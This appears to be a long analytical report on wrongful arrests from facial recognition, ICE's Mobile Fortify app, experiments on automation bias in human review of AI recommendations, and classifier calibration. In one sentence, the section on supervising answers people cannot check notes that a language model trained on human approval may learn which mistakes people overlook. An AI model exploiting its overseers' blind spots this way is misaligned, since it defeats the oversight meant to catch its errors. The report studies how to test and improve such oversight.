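| Rank One algorithm, 49 million images | 243 | Ninth, in an expired driving licence photo |
| NEC algorithm, same images | 243 | Nowhere |
| FBI system | 0 | Nowhere |

The database also held the photograph from Williams's current licence, which neither algorithm returned. This was probably the clearest warning, because a search that had recognised him should have found both photographs. The other two results are weaker evidence about Williams himself, because the NEC algorithm dated from about 2011 and was unlikely to handle such a poor image, and King thinks the FBI system probably could not extract reliable features from it. Their probable difficulty with the image was still a good reason to distrust any result from it.

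The analyst picked Williams by eye from the 486 candidates. She rated the probe image "poor" and recorded that eight of the 13 features on her form were wholly or partly hidden. A supervisor, who received only the probe image and the licence photo, approved her choice within four minutes. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause, the standard of evidence US police need for an arrest.

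In July 2019 detectives showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a contractor who worked on security for the shop, and she chose him. The detective then applied for a warrant, writing that "Face recognition came back with a hit." The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the search and the line-up were.

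Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video. The police had ten months between the search and the arrest to find out where Williams was on the day of the theft, so urgency cannot explain their failure to check.

### Why the line-up confirmed so little

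The contractor had not seen the theft, so she could not provide new evidence by recognising someone from memory, as an eyewitness can. She had watched the same video as the police, and she compared the six photographs with a still from it. This repeated the analyst's comparison, using the same bad image.

The search had also made Williams more likely to be picked from the line-up. The software had selected him from millions of people because he resembled the man in the still, whereas the five "fillers", people known to be innocent, came from photographs that a detective had saved. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, concludes that Williams was very probably the best match of the six whether or not he was guilty. Kovera, a psychologist, also wrote for Williams's side.

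How much an identification should count depends on how often people would pick an innocent suspect:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one)

In an experiment by Megreya and Burton, which Kovera cites, volunteers looked at a live person and ten photographs at the same time. When the person's photograph was among the ten, 67% chose it. When it wasn't, 38% chose somebody else's.

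| Who attracts the mistaken choices | Chance of picking an innocent suspect | Chance of guilt after being picked |
|---|---|---|
| All ten photographs equally | 3.8% | 48% |
| Only the suspect, as the one lookalike | 38% | 8.5% |

A real line-up would fall somewhere between these rows, but one built around a lookalike is closer to the second. After a positive identification, the probability of guilt would be close to 50% in a fair line-up, but the suspect in a lookalike line-up would very probably be innocent.

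Other details also weakened the identification. The contractor knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect, and the detective who knew which photograph showed the suspect stayed in the room. In one experiment where the culprit was not in the line-up, 78% of witnesses chose somebody when the instructions implied he was there, compared with 33% when the instructions were neutral. The contractor also took seven minutes to decide, and Kovera notes that accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds. But the research on speed concerns recognition from memory, so it may not apply to someone comparing pictures.

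Two alignment ideas, calibration and oversight, help to explain the arrest. The detective treated a ranked candidate as a "hit", which is a failure of calibration. Oversight failed because the analyst, the supervisor and the contractor were supposed to correct the software but all relied on the same image that had produced the wrong match. A phone record or an alibi could have exposed the error because neither depends on what Williams looked like.

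### The 2024 settlement

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city did not admit liability. The new police rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Several of the rules address specific failures in Williams's case.

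| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule now |
|---|---|
| Police ran a search over a shop theft | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion |
| A search result and a line-up led to his arrest | Police need further independent, reliable evidence for an arrest or warrant |
| The search result was the only reason to put him in a line-up | Police need independent evidence before holding a photo line-up |
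| The person choosing had seen only the video and knew of the match | Witnesses must have seen the suspect in person, and officers may not tell them about the search |
| A detective who knew the suspect was in the room | The officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is |

Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows. If prosecutors file charges, the police must give them the report on the search. The report must describe flaws in the probe image and any edits to it, and list the dates of the person's other photographs in the database. The form has no box for the candidate's rank or score. A prosecutor handling a case like Williams's would therefore learn that a newer photograph existed, but might not learn that the search had not returned it or that the older one ranked ninth.

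The police also agreed to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) describes the policies as the best in the country for forces that insist on using the technology. The ACLU helped negotiate the policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but the requirement for independent evidence addresses the main mistake.

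### Arrests since then

King counted five known wrongful arrests in May 2023. The ACLU of Florida put the figure at 15 in June 2026, when it announced a lawsuit by one of those arrested, Robert Dillon.

Dillon lives in Fort Myers, hundreds of miles from the Jacksonville Beach McDonald's where police were looking for a suspect in November 2023. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who sought the warrant left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial, and a search of licence plate readers that had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that time. Dillon had told the officer about a scar from his hairline to his nose, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*.

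Biometric Update reports that the police responded that two witnesses had identified Dillon as the man they saw. This is better evidence than Detroit police had, because these witnesses had seen the suspect. But software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect, and the witnesses chose him from a group of similar photographs, so much of the problem in the table remains.

Searching a large database makes cases like this more likely, because the closest lookalike may live anywhere. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she was detained for six months over bank thefts in North Dakota and is suing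 for $10 million. Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). ACLU (2026), a letter to a Maryland police chief, describes Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident who spent months in a Maryland jail although she had never been to the state. Checking whether a suspect was anywhere near the crime is an obvious step before an arrest.

Police can also act on a match from a private company's system. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) describes the arrest of Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, after a casino's system matched his face. According to Killinger's amended complaint, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on such a match required corroboration and that there had been none.

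Officers in several of these cases had the right rule and did not follow it. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, once said he would probably "kick you out of my office" if a detective offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause, according to News From The States. Yet *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that Waters's officers arrested another innocent man, who lost $45,000. A warning printed on a search result does little if a detective can ignore it and apply for a warrant on their own. Detroit's requirement for a commander's written approval is a stronger safeguard, provided the commander asks what other evidence there is.

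### What police gain and what nobody counts

Police have a serious case for using these searches. No person could look through 49 million photographs, and a lead that takes minutes may save weeks of work. In 2018 Maryland police used a facial recognition search to identify the man who had shot and killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper. He was already in custody and refusing to cooperate, so the search carried little risk of sending officers to an innocent person's door. Some forces have added safeguards to the usual rule that a result is only a lead. According to PBS, Detroit had restricted searches to still photographs and violent crimes before it settled with Williams.

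A solved case does not show how many other searches named the wrong person, or whether detectives would have found the culprit anyway. Similarly, a count of wrongful arrests does not give an error rate without the total number of arrests that followed a match. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 such arrests but 0.01% of 150,000. The true number is probably higher than 15, because suspects often do not know that police ran a search. In a brief supporting another woman arrested in Detroit, ACLU (2024) cites a Washington Post investigation that found police seldom disclose these searches.

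The most useful figure would be the share of followed leads that named the right person. Detroit's police now publish weekly counts of searches, leads and searches that produced no lead, and an annual count of cases in which the technology "assisted". They could add the outcome of each lead with little extra work. Their audit comes closer to this figure by listing all the arrests that followed a lead, but the presence or absence of independent evidence doesn't establish whether the police arrested the right person.

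### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use the phone app Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face and search government databases for a match. The app can also read fingerprints through the camera. According to SAN's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*, user manuals that leaked in 2025 gave the number of images as 200 million. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found in federal records that the app's databases held more than 1.2 billion. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, has named the Japanese company NEC as the vendor.

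A database of that size needs an extremely strict threshold. In the 2023 British test, NEC software at its default setting wrongly matched about one in 59 million pairs of different people. At that rate, a search of 1.2 billion images would return about 20 wrong photographs. For only one search in 100 to produce a wrong match, the rate would have to be about 2,000 times lower, which would be harder to achieve with an officer's snapshot taken on a dark street. DHS may use a much stricter setting than the London police did, or search only part of the database at once.

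Even if the app identifies the right person, it could give the wrong immigration status because the government record it relies on could be out of date. For example, the person may have become a citizen since officials last updated the record.

Officials have reportedly given a match more weight than Detroit's old procedures did. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told his side that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app indicated the person was an alien, according to *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. This is a political opponent's account of what ICE said, so the written instructions to officers would be better evidence. DHS records suggest the app is less capable than that account implies. Wired found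 that it does not verify the identities of the people agents stop, according to an extract on beSpacific.

Other parts of DHS are more careful. In a letter to the department, a coalition led by the privacy group EPIC (2025) points out that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the airport security agency check identity documents when there is a problem with a match. An agency that instead lets a match override a document gives up its main protection against false matches.

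Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, cites a report by 404 Media that the app misidentified the same woman twice. Agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to the vendor Facia's (2026) summary of Illinois court papers. With 100,000 scans, an error rate of 1% would mean 1,000 wrong results. The one known case is almost no evidence of the app's accuracy, because nobody has published how many of the matches officers checked against other evidence.

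The government wants more officers to have such tools. CBP released a version for local police in November 2025. Just Futures Law says the app reportedly withheld personal details and showed an instruction either to release the person or to contact ICE. By February 2026 it had disappeared from Google's app store. In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed a plan to give an app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the figure at over 1,200 departments in 32 states, with 250 million images to search.

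Showing less personal information protects privacy, but it also makes errors harder to catch. An officer who sees a name and a photograph can notice if they do not match the person. Detroit's officers could not use the app under their current rules, which ban both mobile facial recognition and any use of the technology to assess immigration status.

### Refusing or contesting a match

People cannot decline a Mobile Fortify scan, according to a DHS privacy document that EPIC describes. The government keeps the data for 15 years, including data on US citizens. Several senators have asked ICE to stop using the app, and EPIC's coalition demanded the same in November 2025. DHS also weakened its privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on facial recognition, according to *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), a summary of Wired's reporting by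 the campaign site Ban the Cams.

If Thompson's account is right, a citizen whom the app misidentifies cannot reliably correct the mistake on the street, since even a birth certificate may not be enough. A lawyer could challenge the match later, but by then the person might have spent days in detention.

Criminal suspects have stronger protection, at least in principle. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined to give the detective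 immunity at this stage. The ruling does not decide whether the detective relied on the match alone, as Osorio alleges.

In an Ohio murder case, police thought a man on a shop's video looked like the gunman because of his build, hair, clothes and walk. They used facial recognition to identify the man in the shop. Even a perfect match would have shown only who he was, not whether he was the gunman. According to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, the judge held that the match did not amount to probable cause and excluded the evidence police found with the resulting search warrant. Police who corroborate a match poorly can therefore also lose a case against someone who may be guilty.

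A suspect can contest a match only if he knows about it and has the details of the search. In an affidavit for another case, Garvie explains that if the database contained a defendant's photograph but the search didn't return it, that can cast doubt on the identification. The defence also needs to know about any edits to the probe photo. Williams's lawyers got this kind of information only by suing, more than a year after his arrest. A defendant who received the full candidate lists with the charges could have pointed out at the first hearing that his licence photo was missing from them.

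## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Nearly every system described so far relies on a person to catch the classifier's mistakes. Researchers can seldom tell from real operations how well people do this, because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. In an experiment, they decide which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, or undue distrust, in which people reject a machine's output even when the machine is more reliable than they are. Both can lead to deaths. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how American Patriot missile crews followed their system's threat classifications during the 2003 Iraq war and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the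 crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

### Random advice about drone targets

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play a drone operator who must kill enemies and spare civilians. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each marking the place as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

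| | Students in a laboratory | US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Fired or held fire against their first identification when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answers about 98% of the time. It agreed in half the trials, so accuracy across all trials would have fallen roughly half as much as in the table.

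The robot's charm explains little of this. A life-sized humanoid in the room swayed students no more than a projection of it did. In the online experiment, people still changed their answers in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot was guessing and deserved no trust, but participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover this. Someone who is right 65% of the time, and who believes an independent partner is right 80% of the time, should expect the partner to be right in 68% of their disagreements. Changing the answer would then be sensible, and the mistake would be the belief about the partner. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although it had told them that it could make mistakes. The experiment therefore measures people's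 default trust in an untested machine, which was high.

The task tested memory for symbols, which is very different from examining a target. None of the participants took part as a military analyst or had other evidence to consult. One mildly encouraging result was that they were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser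 was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This figure counts every recommendation, including those that agreed with the participant's first answer, which makes it look far lower than the rate in the drone experiment. If half the recommendations disagreed with the first answer, and participants changed their answers only then, they did so in about 46% of disagreements.

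People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the knowledge and experience scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so the figure for the most knowledgeable is based on relatively few people.

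Many of the recommendations were correct, so changing an answer was often the right choice. Participants were also poor at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have nothing to lose by taking advice. The experiment shows who defers to a machine, but it is weaker evidence of whether a competent analyst would catch an error.

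### West Point cadets and the public

In 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* repeated this experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

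This is the best evidence here that future officers may resist bad advice better than civilians do. But the cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public. Someone who can see that a wing has the wrong shape has a reason to reject the AI's answer. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, before AI tools became common, and according to the paper, the study cannot prove that military training made the difference.

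The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the young civilians. An army should want trust to rise with evidence of reliability. But the cadets were volunteers answering a short survey for course credit, and an officer with hundreds of nominations waiting may behave differently.

The paper also reports "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials for both groups, but this is poor evidence of undue distrust because the figure probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who kept it. If it counted only rejections of correct recommendations, and the AI was right in about half the trials, people would have rejected roughly 90% of its correct recommendations, which seems implausibly high.

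*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military moral dilemmas, reports clearer signs of distrust. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may be more willing to believe a machine about what a picture shows than about whether to attack. Being cautious about the second would not help much if they had already accepted a wrong identification, and people in the drone experiment relied on the robot's identifications when deciding whether to fire.

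### Explanations, haste and rare errors

Professionals are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, nearly half of whom came from the aircraft study. In one experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell even among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%, and it fell further among the least experienced, from 80% to 20%.

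The review covers only experiments that examined automation bias or over-reliance, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Three of its studies, including one by Selten and colleagues with 124 police officers, found no automation bias. People mostly accepted advice that matched what they already thought. This could be just as harmful in targeting, because an analyst who already suspects a man would readily believe a high score.

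Romeo and Conti find that explaining an AI's output often fails to improve people's decisions and can make them trust wrong answers more. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In other experiments, very simple explanations misled psychiatrists who were choosing antidepressants, and complex explanations made a hiring task more mentally demanding. Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, gave 731 people mazes to solve and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation easy to use.

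In an experiment by Cao and colleagues that the review describes, people followed the AI more when they had less time to decide after seeing its suggestion. Having more time to study the problem before seeing it made them trust their own judgement more. The experiment had only 40 participants, and the effect was weaker in spatial reasoning than in estimating quantities. The aircraft experiment is less informative about haste because its harder rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft.

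The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better classifier can therefore leave more errors uncaught. If an upgrade cuts the wrong nominations in a list from 100 to 60, but reviewers become less vigilant and catch 10% of them instead of 50%, they will approve 54 wrong nominations instead of 50.

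Matzen and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti also review, found that people had more trouble spotting a target that the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. A false alarm draws the reviewer's eye to the right place, but nothing draws it to a bystander the AI has left unmarked.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a classifier nominates 1,000 targets, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. The table compares three reviewers. The shares of correct nominations they reject are invented, but reviewers who become more suspicious will usually reject more correct nominations as well as more wrong ones.

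| Errors caught | Good nominations rejected | Wrong targets approved | Good targets approved | Share of approved targets that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90 | 891 | 90.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 855 | 94.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 720 | 98.6% |

Catching 10% of the errors barely improves the list. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% removes another 40 wrong targets but also loses 135 good ones, more than three for each extra error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the targets. A commander might accept the loss for buildings, which analysts can recheck the next day. Although approving a wrong target could kill a family, the choice would be harder for missile launchers that are about to fire.

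The number of nominations a reviewer rejects doesn't show whether the review improves accuracy. If 90% of nominations are correct, a reviewer who rejects 100 at random will, on average, remove 90 correct ones and ten wrong ones, leaving a shorter list that is still 90% correct. A better measure is the share of correct nominations approved divided by the share of wrong nominations approved. The odds that an approved target is correct are the odds before review multiplied by this ratio.

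The ratio is 1 for a reviewer who approves everything or rejects at random. For the reviewers in the table, it is 1.1, 1.9 and 8. An army needs both shares to calculate the ratio, and the number of errors caught is not a substitute because a reviewer can raise it just by rejecting more recommendations, right or wrong.

Measuring how often people agree with the machine can't replace these experiments. The EDPS cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The police may have approved the recommendations carelessly, or the system may have been accurate. In the example above, a perfect reviewer and the reviewer who drew lots would both agree with the classifier 90% of the time.

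### Why the same evidence adds little

To reject wrong nominations more often than good ones, a reviewer needs some information that distinguishes them. In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong nominations, 80 come from phones that changed hands, which the phone records don't show, and 20 come from software faults that a person reading the records could see. An analyst who has only those records can reliably catch at most 20 of the errors, and a second analyst with the same records would have the same limit. If a different source, such as an informant, revealed half of the changed phones, the analyst could catch another 40.

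An explanation of the score usually has the same limit. It might show that calls to a known militant raised a man's score, but not that his brother made them.

Pictures are a partial exception, because an analyst may recognise a grain lorry that the detector marked as a launcher. But if the photograph is too blurred to tell a lorry from a launcher, the analyst and the detector both need a better one.

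### Testing the remedies

Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is a popular remedy with some support. Agudo and colleagues, in a study that Romeo and Conti describe, found that people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt first were more likely to side with it when it was wrong. But participants in the drone and aircraft experiments all gave their own answers first, and many then abandoned them. Deciding first is still useful because it leaves a record of how often people gave up a correct answer after seeing the machine's. It works only when the reviewer can form an independent opinion, and an analyst cannot do that from a stranger's phone records in 20 seconds, the time one officer said he spent on each Lavender target.

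Planting errors among the recommendations would directly measure how often reviewers catch them. Airport screeners already work with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends such tests to keep people alert, but offers no measurements of how well they work. An army could similarly add false nominations to the review queue. If reviewers caught 25 of 50, a 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 37% to 63%, which is precise enough to show whether they were approving almost everything. Adding nominations known to be correct would show how many of those reviewers reject. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including those caused by old records and borrowed phones, and a separate safeguard would have to stop any planted target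 from reaching a weapon.

A second reviewer helps most when the two work separately and have different evidence. If each independently catches half the errors, and either can reject a nomination, 25 of the 100 errors get through. But if each also rejects 5% of the good nominations, they lose about 88 of the 900, almost twice as many as one reviewer would. If both rely on the same misleading records, the second may catch nothing new. The EDPS suggests having the two assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's answer, so that neither sways the other.

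Giving reviewers independent evidence has the strongest rationale, but it helps only if they use it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters shut it down even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Reviewers may therefore have to record what the independent evidence showed before the software accepts their approval. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

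Workload limits would give reviewers time to check recommendations, but only if commanders held back the nominations that nobody had time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, and they treat the hasty approvals reported in Gaza as misuse of the system. The distinction matters because training reviewers to be more sceptical cannot help if commanders give them no time to check.

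Incentives can undo the other remedies. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's, and they tended to put their company's interests first. An analyst whose superiors are pressing for targets is in a similar position.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose deliberate friction, meaning features that slow people down and make them think. A "reflection machine" shows the reviewer questions, such as what else could explain the evidence. A "defeater" shows a reason to doubt the output. It might warn that a photograph is seven years old, which casts doubt on the data, or display a sports field beside a building marked as military, which casts doubt on the conclusion. Defeaters seem more promising for targeting because they give the reviewer new evidence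 to weigh.

The proposal is philosophical and includes no experiment, but there is related evidence. In a study of 199 people choosing ingredients for meals, Buçinca and colleagues tried making participants decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it or ask for it. Romeo and Conti report that these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People liked them less, which may be a problem for a company selling such software. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that friction suits decisions that aren't urgent, that too many warnings could overwhelm people, and that answering the questions could become a formality. Planting errors in the recommendations could show when that had happened.

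### Supervising answers that people cannot check

In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that industrial operators had to monitor automatic controls installed because they did the job better than the operators. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty with AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge. One proposal, amplified oversight (described in the first section), has the AI help explain its outputs. The experiments suggest that developers should test such help by counting how many wrong answers people accept with and without it. Asking people whether the help was useful could give the opposite result, since Buçinca's participants preferred the systems that did less to keep them from accepting wrong answers.

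The maze experiment suggests that an explanation can help if it makes an answer easier to check than to work out. For example, a language model might divide a long proof into steps that a person can verify one at a time, and those steps contain everything needed to judge the proof. A person can also verify each call behind a man's suspicion score, but still not learn whether he is a militant, because the phone records may not contain enough information to tell.

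The comparison with language models also fails in a way that favours classifiers. A language model trained on people's approval can learn which mistakes they overlook, so its errors may become more persuasive over time. An object detector with fixed software does not adapt to its reviewers, so the share of its errors they catch should stay the same from month to month if the images, workload and staff do not change.

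Testing reviewers is often harder when they check classifiers. Alignment researchers can give supervisors questions whose answers the researchers already know, then measure how many mistakes the supervisors miss. An army can do this with photographs of its own vehicles. For suspicion scores, it would need cases in which it had established a person's innocence or membership without using phone records, and it may have very few.

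## Experiments on overconfident and deceived image classifiers

A reviewer who doesn't have time to check every output could use the classifier's confidence scores to pick out the doubtful ones. How well this works depends on how well calibrated the scores are. In recent experiments, image classifiers were well calibrated on pictures similar to their training images, but often badly overconfident when conditions changed.

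### Measuring overconfidence

To measure calibration, researchers run a classifier on labelled test images, group its outputs by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. If 200 detections score 0.9 and 150 of them are correct, the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of outputs × size of the gap)

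| Score | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Here the ECE is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08. The ECE doesn't measure the direction of each gap, so researchers also subtract average accuracy from average confidence. A positive result means overconfidence.

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can achieve a low ECE by predicting the base rate for every input. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a missile launcher, a detector that gives every vehicle a 0.1% chance of being a launcher has an ECE of zero but doesn't help find launchers.

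For object detectors, researchers must also decide how closely a box has to fit an object to count as correct, and whether to average errors over detections or over whole images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of detecting people in infrared drone images, finds that both choices change the measured error. The ECE also covers only the objects that the detector marked, because a person the detector missed has no score to calibrate.

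### Rescaling, abstention and sets of labels

The usual way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling. A classifier produces a raw score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number, T, before this conversion. T is chosen to fit a set of labelled images. With two categories and a T of 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which would correct the first row of the table. Temperature scaling doesn't change which category is most likely, so it doesn't correct any wrong answers.

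An abstention rule, like the one suggested earlier for old target records, can also use confidence scores and pass low-scoring images to a person. This works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain how past cases can determine a set that contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to frames from drone videos on YouTube. The classifier learned from 386 images to recognise seven kinds of event, including fires, floods and traffic collisions. Another 261 labelled images set the threshold:

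1. For each of the 261 images, subtract the probability that the classifier gave the correct label from 1. A high result means that the classifier found the correct label surprising.
2. Sort the results and, for a 90% target, take the 236th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, calculate the same figure for every label and keep the labels at or below the threshold.

Over 50 random splits of the data, the smallest model's sets contained the right label 91% of the time and had 1.75 labels on average. Choosing labels at random would have required about 6.3 of the seven to be right about as often. In the worst split, only 83% of the sets contained the right label.

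A picture of a traffic collision, lit so that it looked like a fire, received both labels. An analyst who saw both "missile launcher" and "grain lorry" in a set of labels would similarly know that the image alone was not enough to tell which was correct.

This method needs more labelled examples to meet a stricter target. For a 99% target it needs at least 99, because with fewer it can meet the target only by returning every label. An army may not have that many pictures of an opponent's newest launcher.

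### Cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity. The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 models.

| Added to the images | None | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
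| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

On clean images, the average expected calibration error was below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all of the error was overconfidence. At that level cloud covers the whole picture, so a person might not recognise the scene either, but would know that cloud was blocking the view.

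Temperature scaling did not help, because the researchers had chosen T using clean images, as developers normally have to before a system is used. For the models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, the ECE under level 3 cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A different type of classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

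Abstention was also unreliable. Discarding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to zero as conditions worsened. By then, the classifier was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so this method was no better than discarding answers at random.

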